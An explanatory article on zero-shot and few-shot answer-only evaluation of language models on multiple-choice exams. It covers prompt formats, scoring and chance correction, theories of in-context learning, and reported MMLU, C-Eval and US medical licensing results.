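# Zero-shot and few-shot answer-only evaluation of language models on multiple-choice expert questions

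## How an answer-only test is put to a model and scored

Zero-shot and few-shot answer-only evaluation are two ways of giving a language model a multiple-choice exam. In both, the model must give the letter of one option without writing any reasoning first. A zero-shot prompt contains the exam question, perhaps with an instruction, but no solved questions. A few-shot prompt puts a few solved questions, called demonstrations, before the exam question, usually five. The same model can get different scores on the same exam under the two prompts. Researchers use these tests to compare models on law, medicine, accounting and many other subjects.

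A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program then picks a token, for instance the most probable one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process to build whole sentences. As Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* points out, a test can therefore score either the probabilities at a chosen point in the text or the text the model generates.

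How a model continues an exam question depends on its training. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and a model with only this training is called a base model. Given a bare question from an accounting exam, a base model may produce the answer, or it may produce a second question, since one question often follows another in exam papers. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow requests and hold conversations, and it tends to reply in sentences. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, and an answer-only test removes that step.

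### One question under four prompts

Here is an invented question of the kind that a professional accounting exam might contain, set as a zero-shot answer-only prompt:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers)
about professional accounting.

Alder Ltd buys a machine for £50,000. The machine has a useful
life of five years and a residual value of £5,000. Under the
double-declining-balance method, what is the depreciation
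expense for the second year?
A. £9,000
B. £10,800
C. £12,000
D. £20,000
Answer:
```

The right answer is C. The method writes off 40% of the remaining value each year, which is £20,000 in the first year and 40% of £30,000, or £12,000, in the second. Each wrong option is the result of a likely mistake. A comes from using the straight-line method, B from subtracting the residual value too early, and D from giving the figure for the first year.

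The five-shot answer-only prompt adds demonstrations between the opening line and the question:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers)
about professional accounting.

Which statement reports a company's assets and liabilities
at a single date?
A. Income statement
B. Balance sheet
C. Statement of cash flows
D. Statement of retained earnings
Answer: B

[four more solved questions]

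[the Alder question and its options]
Answer:
```

A chain-of-thought prompt invites the model to write out its working before it chooses:

```
[the Alder question and its options]
Answer: Let's think step by step.
```

In a free-response prompt the options disappear and the model must produce the figure itself:

```
Alder Ltd buys a machine for £50,000. [...] what is the
depreciation expense for the second year? Give the amount.
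Answer:
```

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, gave the terms zero-shot and few-shot their present sense. Its few-shot prompts held as many demonstrations as would fit, typically 10 to 100, while its zero-shot prompts held only an instruction in plain language. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. The demonstrations are part of the text the model continues, and they have no effect on the model beyond that prompt.

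Chain-of-thought prompts can also be zero-shot or few-shot. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) used the phrase "Let's think step by step" as a zero-shot prompt. They ran the model once to get the reasoning, then again on the question, the reasoning and a closing phrase such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". In few-shot prompts, every demonstration includes worked reasoning. In *C-EVAL*, a Chinese exam suite of 52 subjects, Huang, Bai and colleagues used answer-only prompts with zero and five demonstrations, but chain-of-thought prompts only with five. Without demonstrations, the reasoning followed no fixed pattern, and the researchers often could not find the chosen letter in it.

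These differences matter a good deal for the Alder question. With chain-of-thought, the model can write down £20,000 and then £30,000 and work from those figures, but with an answer-only prompt, any calculation has to happen inside the computation that produces the next token. The free-response prompt makes lucky guesses and elimination much less useful, but the answers are harder to mark, since somebody must decide whether "about 12k" counts.

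### The MMLU procedure

Most answer-only testing derives from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the MMLU benchmark. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Of the 15,908 questions, 14,079 form the test set, with at least 100 in each subject. Another 1,540 are used for choosing settings, and five in each subject are used only as demonstrations.

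Each prompt opens with the same line as the accounting example, with the name of the subject filled in. The question comes next in a zero-shot test, or after up to five demonstrations with their answers in a few-shot test. Every prompt ends with "Answer: ". The model doesn't generate any text. Instead, the program compares the probabilities the model gives to the tokens A, B, C and D at that point and takes the most probable one as the prediction.

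The five demonstrations are fixed for each subject, so every model sees the same five law questions before each law question it has to answer. This makes scores easier to compare, but it also ties the five-shot score to those particular demonstrations. Hendrycks and colleagues were testing GPT-3, a base model, and the words "(with answers)" make the prompt look like the start of an answer key. In the zero-shot prompt, only the line with those words, the lettered options and the final "Answer:" indicate the form of the reply. The five-shot prompt also includes five examples of a letter following "Answer:".

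### Three ways to record an answer

The MMLU rule, letter-probability scoring, records whichever of the four letters has the highest probability as the next token. It ignores the probabilities of all other tokens. Some tests, such as *PalmX 2025* (2025), a shared test on Arabic and Islamic culture, use code that rescales the four probabilities to add up to one, which doesn't change their order.

In a forced choice of a letter token, the model generates one token and the program blocks everything except A, B, C and D. Taking the most probable of the four gives the same result as letter-probability scoring, but if the program samples in proportion to their probabilities, the recorded answer can change from run to run.

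In generated-text scoring, the model writes a reply as it would for a user, and a rule or a second model extracts the choice. The strictest rule accepts only replies that are exactly one letter. Looser rules search a longer reply for something that looks like an answer.

A made-up example shows how much these can differ. Suppose that after the final "Answer:" of the Alder question, a model assigns a probability of 0.40 to the token "The", 0.22 to C, 0.18 to B, 0.06 to A and 0.04 to D, with the remaining 0.10 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose also that if the program always picks the most probable token, the full reply is "The expense for Alder Ltd is £12,000."

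| Scoring rule | Recorded answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Letter-probability scoring | C | right |
| Forced choice, most probable letter | C | right |
| Forced choice, random draw | C in 44% of draws, B in 36%, A in 12%, D in 8% | varies |
| Generated text, reply must be one letter | none | wrong |
| Generated text, first capital from A to D | A, from "Alder" | wrong |
| Generated text, second model matches the reply to the options | C | right |

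The model is in the same state in every row. Letter-probability scoring gives full credit even though the model puts half of its probability on tokens that are not option letters. The one-letter rule gives no credit for a reply that states the right amount. The rule that finds an answer in the company's name is exaggerated, but not by much, since Kojima and colleagues took the first capital letter they found as the choice. Their rule was more reasonable because their second prompt ended with "the answer is", so a letter was likely to come next.

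Demonstrations can reduce this weakness. If five solved questions lower the probability of "The" from 0.40 to nearly zero without changing the ratios among the four letters, the letter-probability score stays the same and the one-letter score rises. One reason Hugging Face gives for using demonstrations is that they make replies outside the expected range less likely.

The choice of scoring rule depends partly on whether the examiner can see a model's probabilities. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) explains that Stanford's evaluation project switched from token probabilities to generated letters because many companies let outsiders send prompts to a model but do not reveal its probabilities. Claude 3, an instruction-tuned model from Anthropic, then answered in complete sentences even after five demonstrations, until Mai and Liang added the instruction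 "Answer with only a single letter." *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics, still splits models by access. It ranks the options by probability for models with downloadable weights and uses generated text for closed ones, so the two groups are not tested in quite the same way.

When a model answers in generated text, its score also depends on how the answer is extracted. On a set of school mathematics problems, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) scored the same frozen batch of replies from 54.59% to 90.37% by changing only the extraction rule. Using a second model as the extractor can handle more varied replies. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) does this carefully, forbidding the extractor to solve the question itself. The extractor returns one option, "no answer", or "multiple answers" if the reply contradicts itself. The paper reports the share of usable replies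 separately as the Valid Answer Rate, which helps distinguish wrong choices from unreadable ones.

Some evaluations under the same benchmark names score the text of each option instead of its letter. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes one version, cloze scoring, in which the program attaches each option to the question separately, so the model never sees the alternatives. An option's score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Long options tend to get lower sums because they have more tokens, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* divides the sum by the number of tokens. Scoring a single letter avoids this problem, which *PalmX 2025* gives as a reason to score letters. Cloze scoring is closer to what a base model does in training, but it is a different task from choosing among four options in view. Here, "answer-only"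 refers to tests scored by letter.

### Accuracy and chance

Whatever the rule, the headline figure is nearly always accuracy, the share of questions with the right recorded answer. With four options, random guessing gives 25% on average, and this is the chance level. An accuracy of 40% is therefore less impressive than it looks. The usual remedy is a chance-corrected score:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

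The chance-corrected score is 0 at chance level and 1 when every answer is correct. With four options, an accuracy of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20, and 46% becomes 0.28. The correction increases every difference by a third, so a five-shot gain (five-shot accuracy minus zero-shot accuracy) of 6 points becomes 8. *MuseBench* (2026), a test on audiovisual art, applies the formula to each question separately because the number of options varies. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes a similar correction in its rebuilt ranking, where random guessing scores 0 and the maximum is 100.

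Correcting for guessing is older than language models. Frary, in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, a teaching module for people who set exams, describes subtracting a proportion of the wrong answers from the number of right ones. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, scores models this way, giving one point for a right answer and subtracting 1/(k − 1) for a wrong one, where k is the number of options. Averaged over questions that all have k options, this is the same formula, because a − (1 − a)/(k − 1) equals (a − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k), where a is the share of right answers.

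Reading a corrected score of 0.20 as knowledge of a fifth of the answers assumes that an examinee either knows an answer or guesses blindly. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this assumption "usually totally implausible". A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question, and guesses between the other two, will on average get 50% right and a corrected score of 0.33. Chance can also be defined in different ways. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses the accuracy of the best constant answer. Huang and colleagues found that the right answer in MMLU is D in 26.7% of cases and A in 23.1%, so a model that always answers D does slightly better than random guessing.

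Under formula scoring, human examinees can leave a question blank without penalty, but models usually get no such allowance. Inspect Evals' *MMLU*, part of a collection of test code hosted by the UK government, marks any unreadable reply as wrong, so such replies score worse on average than random letters. In its published results, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0% under both the zero-shot and the five-shot prompt because it talked through the problems instead of giving a letter. Corrected for chance, that score is −0.33, whereas random guessing averages 0.

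A low score may come from ignorance of the subject or from a reply in the wrong form, and either problem may affect one prompt more than the other. GPT-3 scored about 37.7% on MMLU with no demonstrations and 43.9% with five, with scoring restricted to the four answer letters. In the Inspect Evals results, which used 200 questions and generated text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 36.0% without demonstrations to 54.5% with them, while GPT-5.1 scored 84.0% both times. Those two prompts also differed in instructions and layout. Brown and colleagues thought the zero-shot setting was in some cases "unfairly hard", since even a person may not see what form of answer is wanted. They also left open whether a model learns a task from the demonstrations or recognises one from its training. It is therefore unclear what the test has measured when the two prompts give different scores.

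## What can make the two scores differ

Including five solved questions in the prompt can raise a model's score without helping it identify more correct options. The examples may make its replies easier to read, or help it match the right letter to an option it has already chosen. They can also lower the score. A simple formula, meant only as an illustration and using invented numbers, helps separate these effects.

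### A simple model of the score

A = v[km + (1 − km)g]

A is accuracy, and the other letters stand for:

- v, the share of replies that the scoring program can read as one of the options
- k, the share of questions whose right option the model can identify
- m, the chance that the model turns an identified option into the right letter
- g, the model's accuracy when it guesses

The model uses knowledge to choose the right letter on a share km of the questions. It guesses on the rest and gets a share g of those right. Unreadable replies count as wrong, so the score is the sum of these two parts multiplied by v, the share of replies that are readable.

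Suppose that a model can identify the right option on 60% of the questions in a four-option accounting exam, and guesses blindly on the others. With no demonstrations, 5% of its replies are unreadable, and it slips on the letter one time in ten:

0.95 × [0.60 × 0.90 + (1 − 0.54) × 0.25] = 0.95 × 0.655 = 62.2%

With five demonstrations, every reply is readable and the letter is right 98% of the time:

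1 × [0.60 × 0.98 + (1 − 0.588) × 0.25] = 69.1%

About half of the 6.9-point five-shot gain comes from more replies being readable, and the other half comes from fewer slips. The value of k is 0.60 both times, so the demonstrations did not teach the model any accounting.

But now set v and m to 1 under both prompts. The formula shrinks to A = k + (1 − k)g, and solving it for k gives the chance-corrected score. The same 62.2% and 69.1% then mean that k rose from 0.496 to 0.588, so the model identified the right option on about nine more questions in every hundred. Better guessing would also fit:

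| Explanation | v | k | m | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better form | 0.95 → 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 → 0.98 | 0.25 |
| More right options identified | 1 | 0.496 → 0.588 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Better guesses | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.25 → 0.407 |

Every row produces the same two scores. Each prompt has four unknowns but only one score, so the two scores alone can't identify the cause of the difference. A longer exam would make both scores more precise, but it wouldn't help to choose between the rows. A gain of zero is just as ambiguous, because if v and m improve as in the first row while k falls from 0.60 to 0.51, the score stays at 62.2%.

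### Measurements that separate the terms

The term v is the easiest to measure, because the examiner only has to count the invalid replies. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, did this for 20 instruction-tuned open models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. They compressed the models to run on modest hardware and accepted a reply only if it was exactly the right label. On average, 51% of replies were one of the permitted letters with no demonstrations and 58% with three, but the difference was not statistically significant.

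Some of the individual changes are much larger than the averages. For one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, demonstrations raised the share of readable replies from 15% to 79% and accuracy from 8.4% to 34.9% when the options were lettered. Without the count of invalid replies, that gain in accuracy would look like strong evidence of learning. When Lim and Lim numbered the options on the same exam, more than 99% of the model's replies were readable under both prompts, and three demonstrations lowered its accuracy by 13.6 points.

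Recent models usually do better. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that 98.49% of replies were valid across its models and prompts, on a task with four permitted labels. But this is an average, and Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0% on MMLU shows that v can still fall sharply for a particular model under a particular rule.

Letter-probability scoring makes v equal to 1 by construction, even when the model would have written something other than one of the options. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built prompts that quoted a multiple-choice question and asked the model to forecast how many of a hundred readers would get it right, choosing from five numbers. On 118 of 120 such prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable next token was an answer letter, and on none was it the start of a forecast. The program still ranked the five numbers. In a larger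 test on three Qwen3 models, forecasts read this way predicted a reader's success no better than chance.

Guo and colleagues propose checking the option mass, the total probability that the model gives to the first tokens of the permitted answers. It was 0.50 in the made-up example about Alder Ltd. If demonstrations raise the option mass without changing the letter-probability score, they have improved only the form of the reply.

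Shuffling the options helps to estimate m. A model that has identified an option should choose the same text in any order, rather than keep choosing a letter it favours. *PageRecall* (2026), a test of question answering from scientific papers, describes a system that had an accuracy of 84% but chose D on 22 of 50 questions and A on only 8. Asking each question in three orders and taking a majority vote raised accuracy on a separate set of questions from 85.4% to 90.2%. That improvement came from just two changed answers, so the uneven choice of letters is stronger evidence of a problem than the higher score is that voting fixes it. Shuffling doesn't isolate g, because any clue in the wording of an option moves with it.

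An examiner can test whether k has changed by altering the demonstrations. Demonstrations with wrong answers, or from an unrelated subject, still show that a letter follows "Answer:". If the gain survives this change, it probably came from v or m, but if it vanishes, the content of the demonstrations mattered. The examiner can also use free-response questions. Without options, there are no letters to confuse and little chance of a lucky guess, so m drops out and g falls close to zero. But k is likely to be lower than in the multiple-choice exam, because producing an answer is harder than recognising one, so it is more useful to compare zero-shot with five-shot free response, using the same marking rule for both.

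### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that unreadable replies are equally likely on easy and hard questions. This is doubtful, because a model may be more likely to write out its reasoning when a question needs a calculation. In Lim and Lim's test, about 56% of the Llama model's readable replies were right with no demonstrations and 44% with three. Under the formula, this drop must come from k, m or g. Part of it may have arisen because the few readable replies without demonstrations came from the easier questions, although the loss with numbered options suggests that some of the drop was real.

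The formula also assumes that a model that knows the answer but slips on the letter guesses again among all four options. If a slip always produces a wrong letter, (1 − km)g becomes (1 − k)g, and the worked example gives 60.8% and 68.8%, a gain of 8.0 points instead of 6.9. How invalid replies are scored matters about as much. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) scores each one 0.25, as if the model had guessed at random. Under that rule, the example's zero-shot score rises to 63.5% and the gain shrinks to 5.6 points.

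Two further assumptions about g may not hold. Its value may differ from 25%, because a model may be able to rule out some options, and it may change with the prompt. In *Lost in the Logic* (2024), a study of logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, GPT-3.5 was right up to 30% of the time when the right answer was at E and as little as 17% when it was at A. The strength of this position bias varied with the number of demonstrations.

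The formula is most useful as a list of possible reasons the two scores differ. It does not explain why demonstrations would change any of its terms, and researchers disagree about that.

### Finding a known task

One theory holds that demonstrations point the model to a task it has already learned. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued for this using GPT-3's translation of French into English. Ten sentence pairs are too few to teach French, they reasoned, so the ability must come from training. They measured quality with BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations. On the larger of the two models they tried, a prompt in the style of the original GPT-3 paper scored 18.7 with no demonstrations and 27.9 with ten. A barer prompt, in which the name of each language came before a colon, scored 33.3 with none and 33.4 with ten. The barer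 prompt without demonstrations therefore beat the GPT-3-style prompt with ten. On the smaller model it fell slightly short, with 23.5 against 25.1. This is one task and one pair of languages, but it shows that demonstrations can raise the score because the zero-shot prompt was poor.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) formalized a similar idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In-context learning is a model's ability to do a task from examples in the prompt. When the prompt is "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish". Neither example mentions Curie, so the examples can only have shown which fact about her to give.

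In their theory, every training document has a hidden concept θ, such as the pattern of a short biography, that governs which words follow which. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. Let S be n demonstrations, x the test question and y a possible answer. For a finite list of concepts, the prediction is an average over all of them:

p(y | S, x) = Σ p(y | S, x, θ) p(θ | S, x)

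Call the concept behind the demonstrations θ*. Applying Bayes' rule to the last factor, and dividing throughout by the probability of the prompt under θ*, gives

p(y | S, x) ∝ Σ p(y | S, x, θ) exp(n·r(θ)) p(θ)

where r(θ) = (1/n) log [p(S, x | θ) / p(S, x | θ*)].

The quantity r(θ) measures how well θ explains the prompt compared with θ*, averaged over the demonstrations. r(θ*) is 0, so the weight exp(n·r) for θ* is 1. If r settles at a negative value for every other concept, their weights shrink towards 0 as n grows, leaving only θ* in the sum. The model then answers as if it had been told the task.

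Suppose an accounting question with no demonstrations leaves a 90% probability that the text is a question paper and a 10% probability that it is an answer key, and each demonstration is four times as probable in an answer key as in a question paper. The probability of an answer key rises to 64% after two demonstrations and 99% after five, so further demonstrations can add very little.

The proof requires the evidence inside each solved example to outweigh the error introduced where one example joins the next. These joins are improbable even under the right concept, because a biography doesn't normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues also assume that the model has matched its training distribution exactly, and they generate text by a much simpler process than human writing. They trained small models on artificial documents built to fit these assumptions. Accuracy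 rose with the number and length of the examples, and in-context learning failed when the prompts used concepts absent from training.

Researchers dispute whether real language models behave this way. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that the models violate the martingale property, which requires that a Bayesian learner's forecasts not drift on average as it samples more data from its own predictions. The looser claim that demonstrations identify a task doesn't depend on exact Bayesian inference.

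People also recognise a task from its form. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) showed people two sentences with an irrelevant remark between them and offered only "Yes" or "No" as answers. Most people did the intended task, which was to judge whether the second sentence followed from the first, and their accuracy was 0.79, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4. Lettered options under a question indicate the task at least as clearly as that format did.

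### Learning a new mapping

According to the rival theory, the model learns something from the demonstrations that it didn't know before. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the examples in a prompt as temporary training data, and the model's computation on the prompt as a learning procedure. The standard test case is a line-fitting problem, which *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) sets out. Each prompt contains pairs (x, y) with

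y = β·x + noise

where β is a list of numbers that stays the same within a prompt and that the model never sees. To predict y for a new x, the model has to estimate β from the pairs. Ridge regression is a good way to do it: choose the β that minimises the squared errors on the pairs plus a penalty on the size of β. A model that does the equivalent can handle a β that never occurred in training, which looking up a known task would not allow.

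The two theories overlap, because ridge regression gives the Bayesian answer when every β is possible beforehand and small values are more likely. They differ on whether the model selects a task from its training or works out a new one from the examples.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) made this distinction testable in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. In task recognition, the model uses the demonstration questions and the set of demonstration answers, but not which answer belongs to which question. In task learning, it also uses the pairing. They tested models with random and meaningless labels and found both abilities. Task learning grew with model size and the number of demonstrations. They left out multiple-choice tests because meaningless labels were hard to apply to them, and they said that what looks like learning might be "an advanced form of 'task recognition'".

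### What each theory predicts for an exam

Suppose five demonstrations precede the Alder question, and none mentions the double-declining-balance method. If demonstrations only point to a task the model already knows, they can't supply the rule, but they can show that the text is an answer key and that a letter comes next. The gain should then come mainly from v and m, level off after the first few demonstrations, and be small for a model that already replies with a letter. A clear instruction should provide much of the same benefit.

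Even so, k could rise. A bare exam question might come from a students' forum, where many of the replies are wrong, and a model continuing that kind of text may choose an option it wouldn't choose when continuing an answer key. In that case, the fact was already in the weights, but the zero-shot prompt didn't bring it out. Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU to measure knowledge acquired in pretraining, and if this explanation is right, a five-shot score can be the better measure of that knowledge.

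According to the learning theory, demonstrations help when they contain something that also holds for the test question, and exam questions have little of that in common. In film review classification, the label "Negative" always goes with the same kind of review, whereas the letter B has no consistent meaning across exam questions. A model might still pick up a rounding convention, or an examiner's habit of making the right option the longest. An answer-only demonstration about depreciation would help less than one might expect, because it shows the right figure without the steps that lead to it.

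Neither theory predicts that five demonstrations without the needed facts will add much to what the model knows. The theories differ when the demonstrations are relevant. If the model learns from demonstrations, correct answers on the same narrow topic should produce a larger gain, and adding more of them should improve the score further. An ordinary five-shot gain can't show which theory is right.

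### How demonstrations can lower a score

Models tend to repeat answers they have seen in the demonstrations. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found that GPT-3 favoured answers that were frequent in the prompt or appeared near its end. On a test with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one, because the model kept repeating the demonstration's topic. Reordering four demonstrations of film reviews changed a small GPT-3 model's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. Zhao and colleagues measured the bias by replacing the test input with "N/A". After one positive and one negative demonstration, the model gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, when it should have favoured neither label.

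In an exam, copying answer letters from the demonstrations would lower m and distort the guesses. If a model that would otherwise score 69.1% copies the last demonstration's letter on a tenth of the questions, and that letter is right a quarter of the time, its score drops to 64.7%. MMLU uses the same demonstrations for every question in a subject, so any bias towards a letter would affect the whole subject and not average out.

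Long demonstrations can also distract the model. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random demonstrations with ones retrieved from training data cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. The retrieved demonstrations were much longer, and using fewer of them to match the total length of the random ones restored accuracy to about 68%. Answer-only demonstrations are short, so length is probably less of a problem for them.

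Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, tried to separate the effects of the demonstrations' length and content inside 12 open models by replacing the demonstrations with random text of equal length. In Llama 3.3 70B, most of the change in internal state came from length, but the small loss in accuracy seemed to come from content. The model scored 58.3% on 204 news items without demonstrations and 55.9% with them. Blocking the final token's access to the demonstrations raised the score to 59.3%. These differences amount to a handful of items in one compressed model.

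The point at which accuracy falls can help identify the cause. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text. Some models kept giving well-formed replies, but 86–100% of their total accuracy loss came at the first demonstration, which the paper attributes to copying. Others lost almost no accuracy at first, then declined as more demonstrations produced more malformed replies. In the formula, the first group's problem was with the choice and the second group's was with v.

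A few-shot prompt may also be unlike anything in the model's training data. Xie and colleagues found that zero-shot beat few-shot in some of their artificial tests. They suspected the unnatural transitions between examples, which did less harm as more examples were added. Reynolds and McDonell saw a similar drop, from 33.3 to 27.6, when they added one demonstration to their bare translation prompt. GPT-3 had treated the example as the start of a story and the next sentence as its continuation.

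Demonstrations can lower accuracy even when their style is familiar to the model, so mismatch can't explain every loss. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave reasoning models worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Some of these models had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's own solutions, and their accuracy still fell. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, accuracy dropped by 1–5% with one demonstration and 4–8% with three. The models copied steps from questions that only looked similar, or failed to apply a useful method to the new problem.

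## Reported scores for the same model and exam under both prompts

GPT-3 scored about 37.7% on MMLU zero-shot and 43.9% five-shot. That is roughly 870 more right answers on the 14,079 test questions, and it raises the chance-corrected score from 0.17 to 0.25. Hendrycks and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily as they added demonstrations. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to 25% under both prompts, so five demonstrations didn't elicit any knowledge those models may have contained.

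Demonstrations also made GPT-3's confidence, the probability it gave to its chosen letter, a better predictor of its accuracy. Across subjects, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy was 0.63 without demonstrations and 0.81 with five.

### Eleven models on C-Eval

Later results showed that demonstrations don't help every model. Huang and colleagues tested 11 models on C-Eval with both prompts. C-Eval covers 52 subjects, including 12 professional qualifications such as those for accountants, physicians and lawyers, and each subject has its own five demonstrations. The models generated a reply, and text-matching rules extracted the answer letter. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the 52 subjects.

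| Model | Zero-shot | Five-shot | Five-shot gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.4 | 68.7 | +2.3 |
| ChatGPT | 51.0 | 54.4 | +3.4 |
| Claude-v1.3 | 50.5 | 54.2 | +3.7 |
| Bloomz-mt | 44.3 | 39.0 | −5.3 |
| GLM-130B | 44.0 | 40.3 | −3.7 |
| Claude-instant-v1.0 | 40.6 | 45.9 | +5.3 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 38.9 | 34.5 | −4.4 |
| LLaMA-65B | 34.7 | 38.8 | +4.1 |
| MOSS | 33.1 | 31.1 | −2.0 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-13B | 30.9 | 26.7 | −4.2 |
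| Chinese-LLaMA-13B | 29.6 | 33.3 | +3.7 |

Six models gained and five lost. Every model's score changed by at least two points, but the gains and losses nearly cancel, so the average change is only 0.3 points.

Some of these changes are large enough to change the ranking, and only the top three models keep their order. Bloomz-mt, an instruction-tuned multilingual model, leads Claude-instant, a lighter model from Anthropic, by 3.7 points under the zero-shot prompt and trails it by 6.9 points under the five-shot prompt. ChatGLM-6B, a conversational model, leads LLaMA-65B, a base model from Meta with more than ten times as many parameters, by 4.2 points under the zero-shot prompt and trails it by 4.3 points under the five-shot prompt.

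On a separate set of 1,346 questions, each of the 11 models moved in the same direction as before, and Bloomz-mt went from 2.7 points ahead of Claude-instant to 9.4 points behind. The reversals were therefore not due to which questions were in the test. However, both sets used the same demonstrations for each subject, so the repeat can't rule out that these demonstrations suited some models better than others.

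All five models that lost accuracy had undergone instruction tuning. Huang and colleagues suggest that this tuning did not include demonstrations, or did not include them properly, so the models became better at following bare instructions and worse at using examples. This is plausible, but GPT-4, ChatGPT and the two Claude models are also tuned to follow instructions, and all four gained accuracy. The hypothesis holds only if their developers handled demonstrations differently, which we can't tell from the scores. The two groups also differ in size and training data. A proper test would require models whose tuning data is known.

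Bloomz-mt lost 3.8 points in science and engineering but 7.9 in social science, where its zero-shot score was much higher. As a share of the zero-shot score above 25%, these losses are nearly equal, at 27% and 28%, while the losses in the humanities and the remaining subjects are 32% and 24%. In the formula A = v[km + (1 − km)g], the score above chance is 0.75km when every reply is readable and guessing is blind. If the model starts giving the wrong letter for options it can identify, at a similar rate in every subject, it loses the most points in the subjects where it can identify the right option most often. A proportional fall in k, the share of questions whose right option it can identify, would produce the same pattern.

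Some of ChatGLM-6B's loss probably came from unreadable replies, because its reported five-shot accuracy is far below random guessing in both advanced mathematics (3.5%) and middle school mathematics (3.4%). These two figures need some caution because the subject scores for science and engineering average 23.2%, whereas the summary lists 30.4% for the same group. Huang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

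The gains on the professional exams were similar to those on C-Eval as a whole. The next table shows the accuracy of three models with no demonstrations and with five.

| Exam | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Claude-instant-v1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 63.4 → 64.6 | 46.3 → 51.7 | 38.1 → 47.2 |
| Tax accountant | 56.0 → 58.0 | 38.4 → 42.0 | 38.1 → 42.7 |
| Legal professional | 55.3 → 54.4 | 40.5 → 44.7 | 36.7 → 39.5 |
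| Physician | 75.6 → 76.8 | 59.4 → 63.7 | 41.5 → 50.6 |
| Fire engineer | 45.0 → 50.0 | 41.5 → 42.6 | 29.4 → 36.5 |
| Average of all 12 | 62.2 → 64.2 | 49.4 → 52.9 | 39.2 → 45.4 |

Claude-instant had the lowest zero-shot scores of the three and gained the most on average. Each model improved on 11 of the 12 exams. GPT-4's drop on the legal exam amounts to about two questions out of roughly 215, so it is weak evidence about law.

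### US medical licensing questions

Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on official practice material for the three-step United States Medical Licensing Examination. They bought two sets of questions from the board that administers the exam. Because the questions are behind a paywall, the models are less likely to have seen them in training.

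| Model and material | Questions | Zero-shot | Five-shot | Five-shot gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Self-Assessment | 2,173 | 83.76 | 86.65 | +2.89 |
| GPT-4, Sample Exam | 376 | 84.31 | 86.70 | +2.39 |
| GPT-3.5, Self-Assessment | 2,173 | 49.10 | 53.61 | +4.51 |
| GPT-3.5, Sample Exam | 376 | 56.91 | 58.78 | +1.87 |

The paper's introduction gives GPT-4's zero-shot averages as 86.65% and 86.7%, but its tables list these as the five-shot averages. The introduction also mislabels GPT-3.5's five-shot averages as zero-shot. Using the introduction's numbers overstates GPT-4's zero-shot accuracy by two to three points, which is the entire gain from five-shot prompting.

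The prompt ends with "Answer:" and an opening bracket, the model generates a single token, and a setting in OpenAI's interface greatly raises the probability of the permitted letters. Nearly every reply should therefore be readable under both prompts, which rules out more readable replies as an explanation of the gain. Demonstrations could still have improved the model's choice of option, its matching of letters to options, or its guesses.

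For each question, Nori and colleagues drew five others at random from the same set of exam material and included them with their answers, instead of using a fixed set of demonstrations. This way, one unlucky set can't affect the whole score. But a candidate for a medical licence doesn't get five solved questions from the same source before each one. The demonstrations also share the style of the test questions and perhaps sometimes their subject, so the five-shot score may reflect more help than demonstrations from another source would give.

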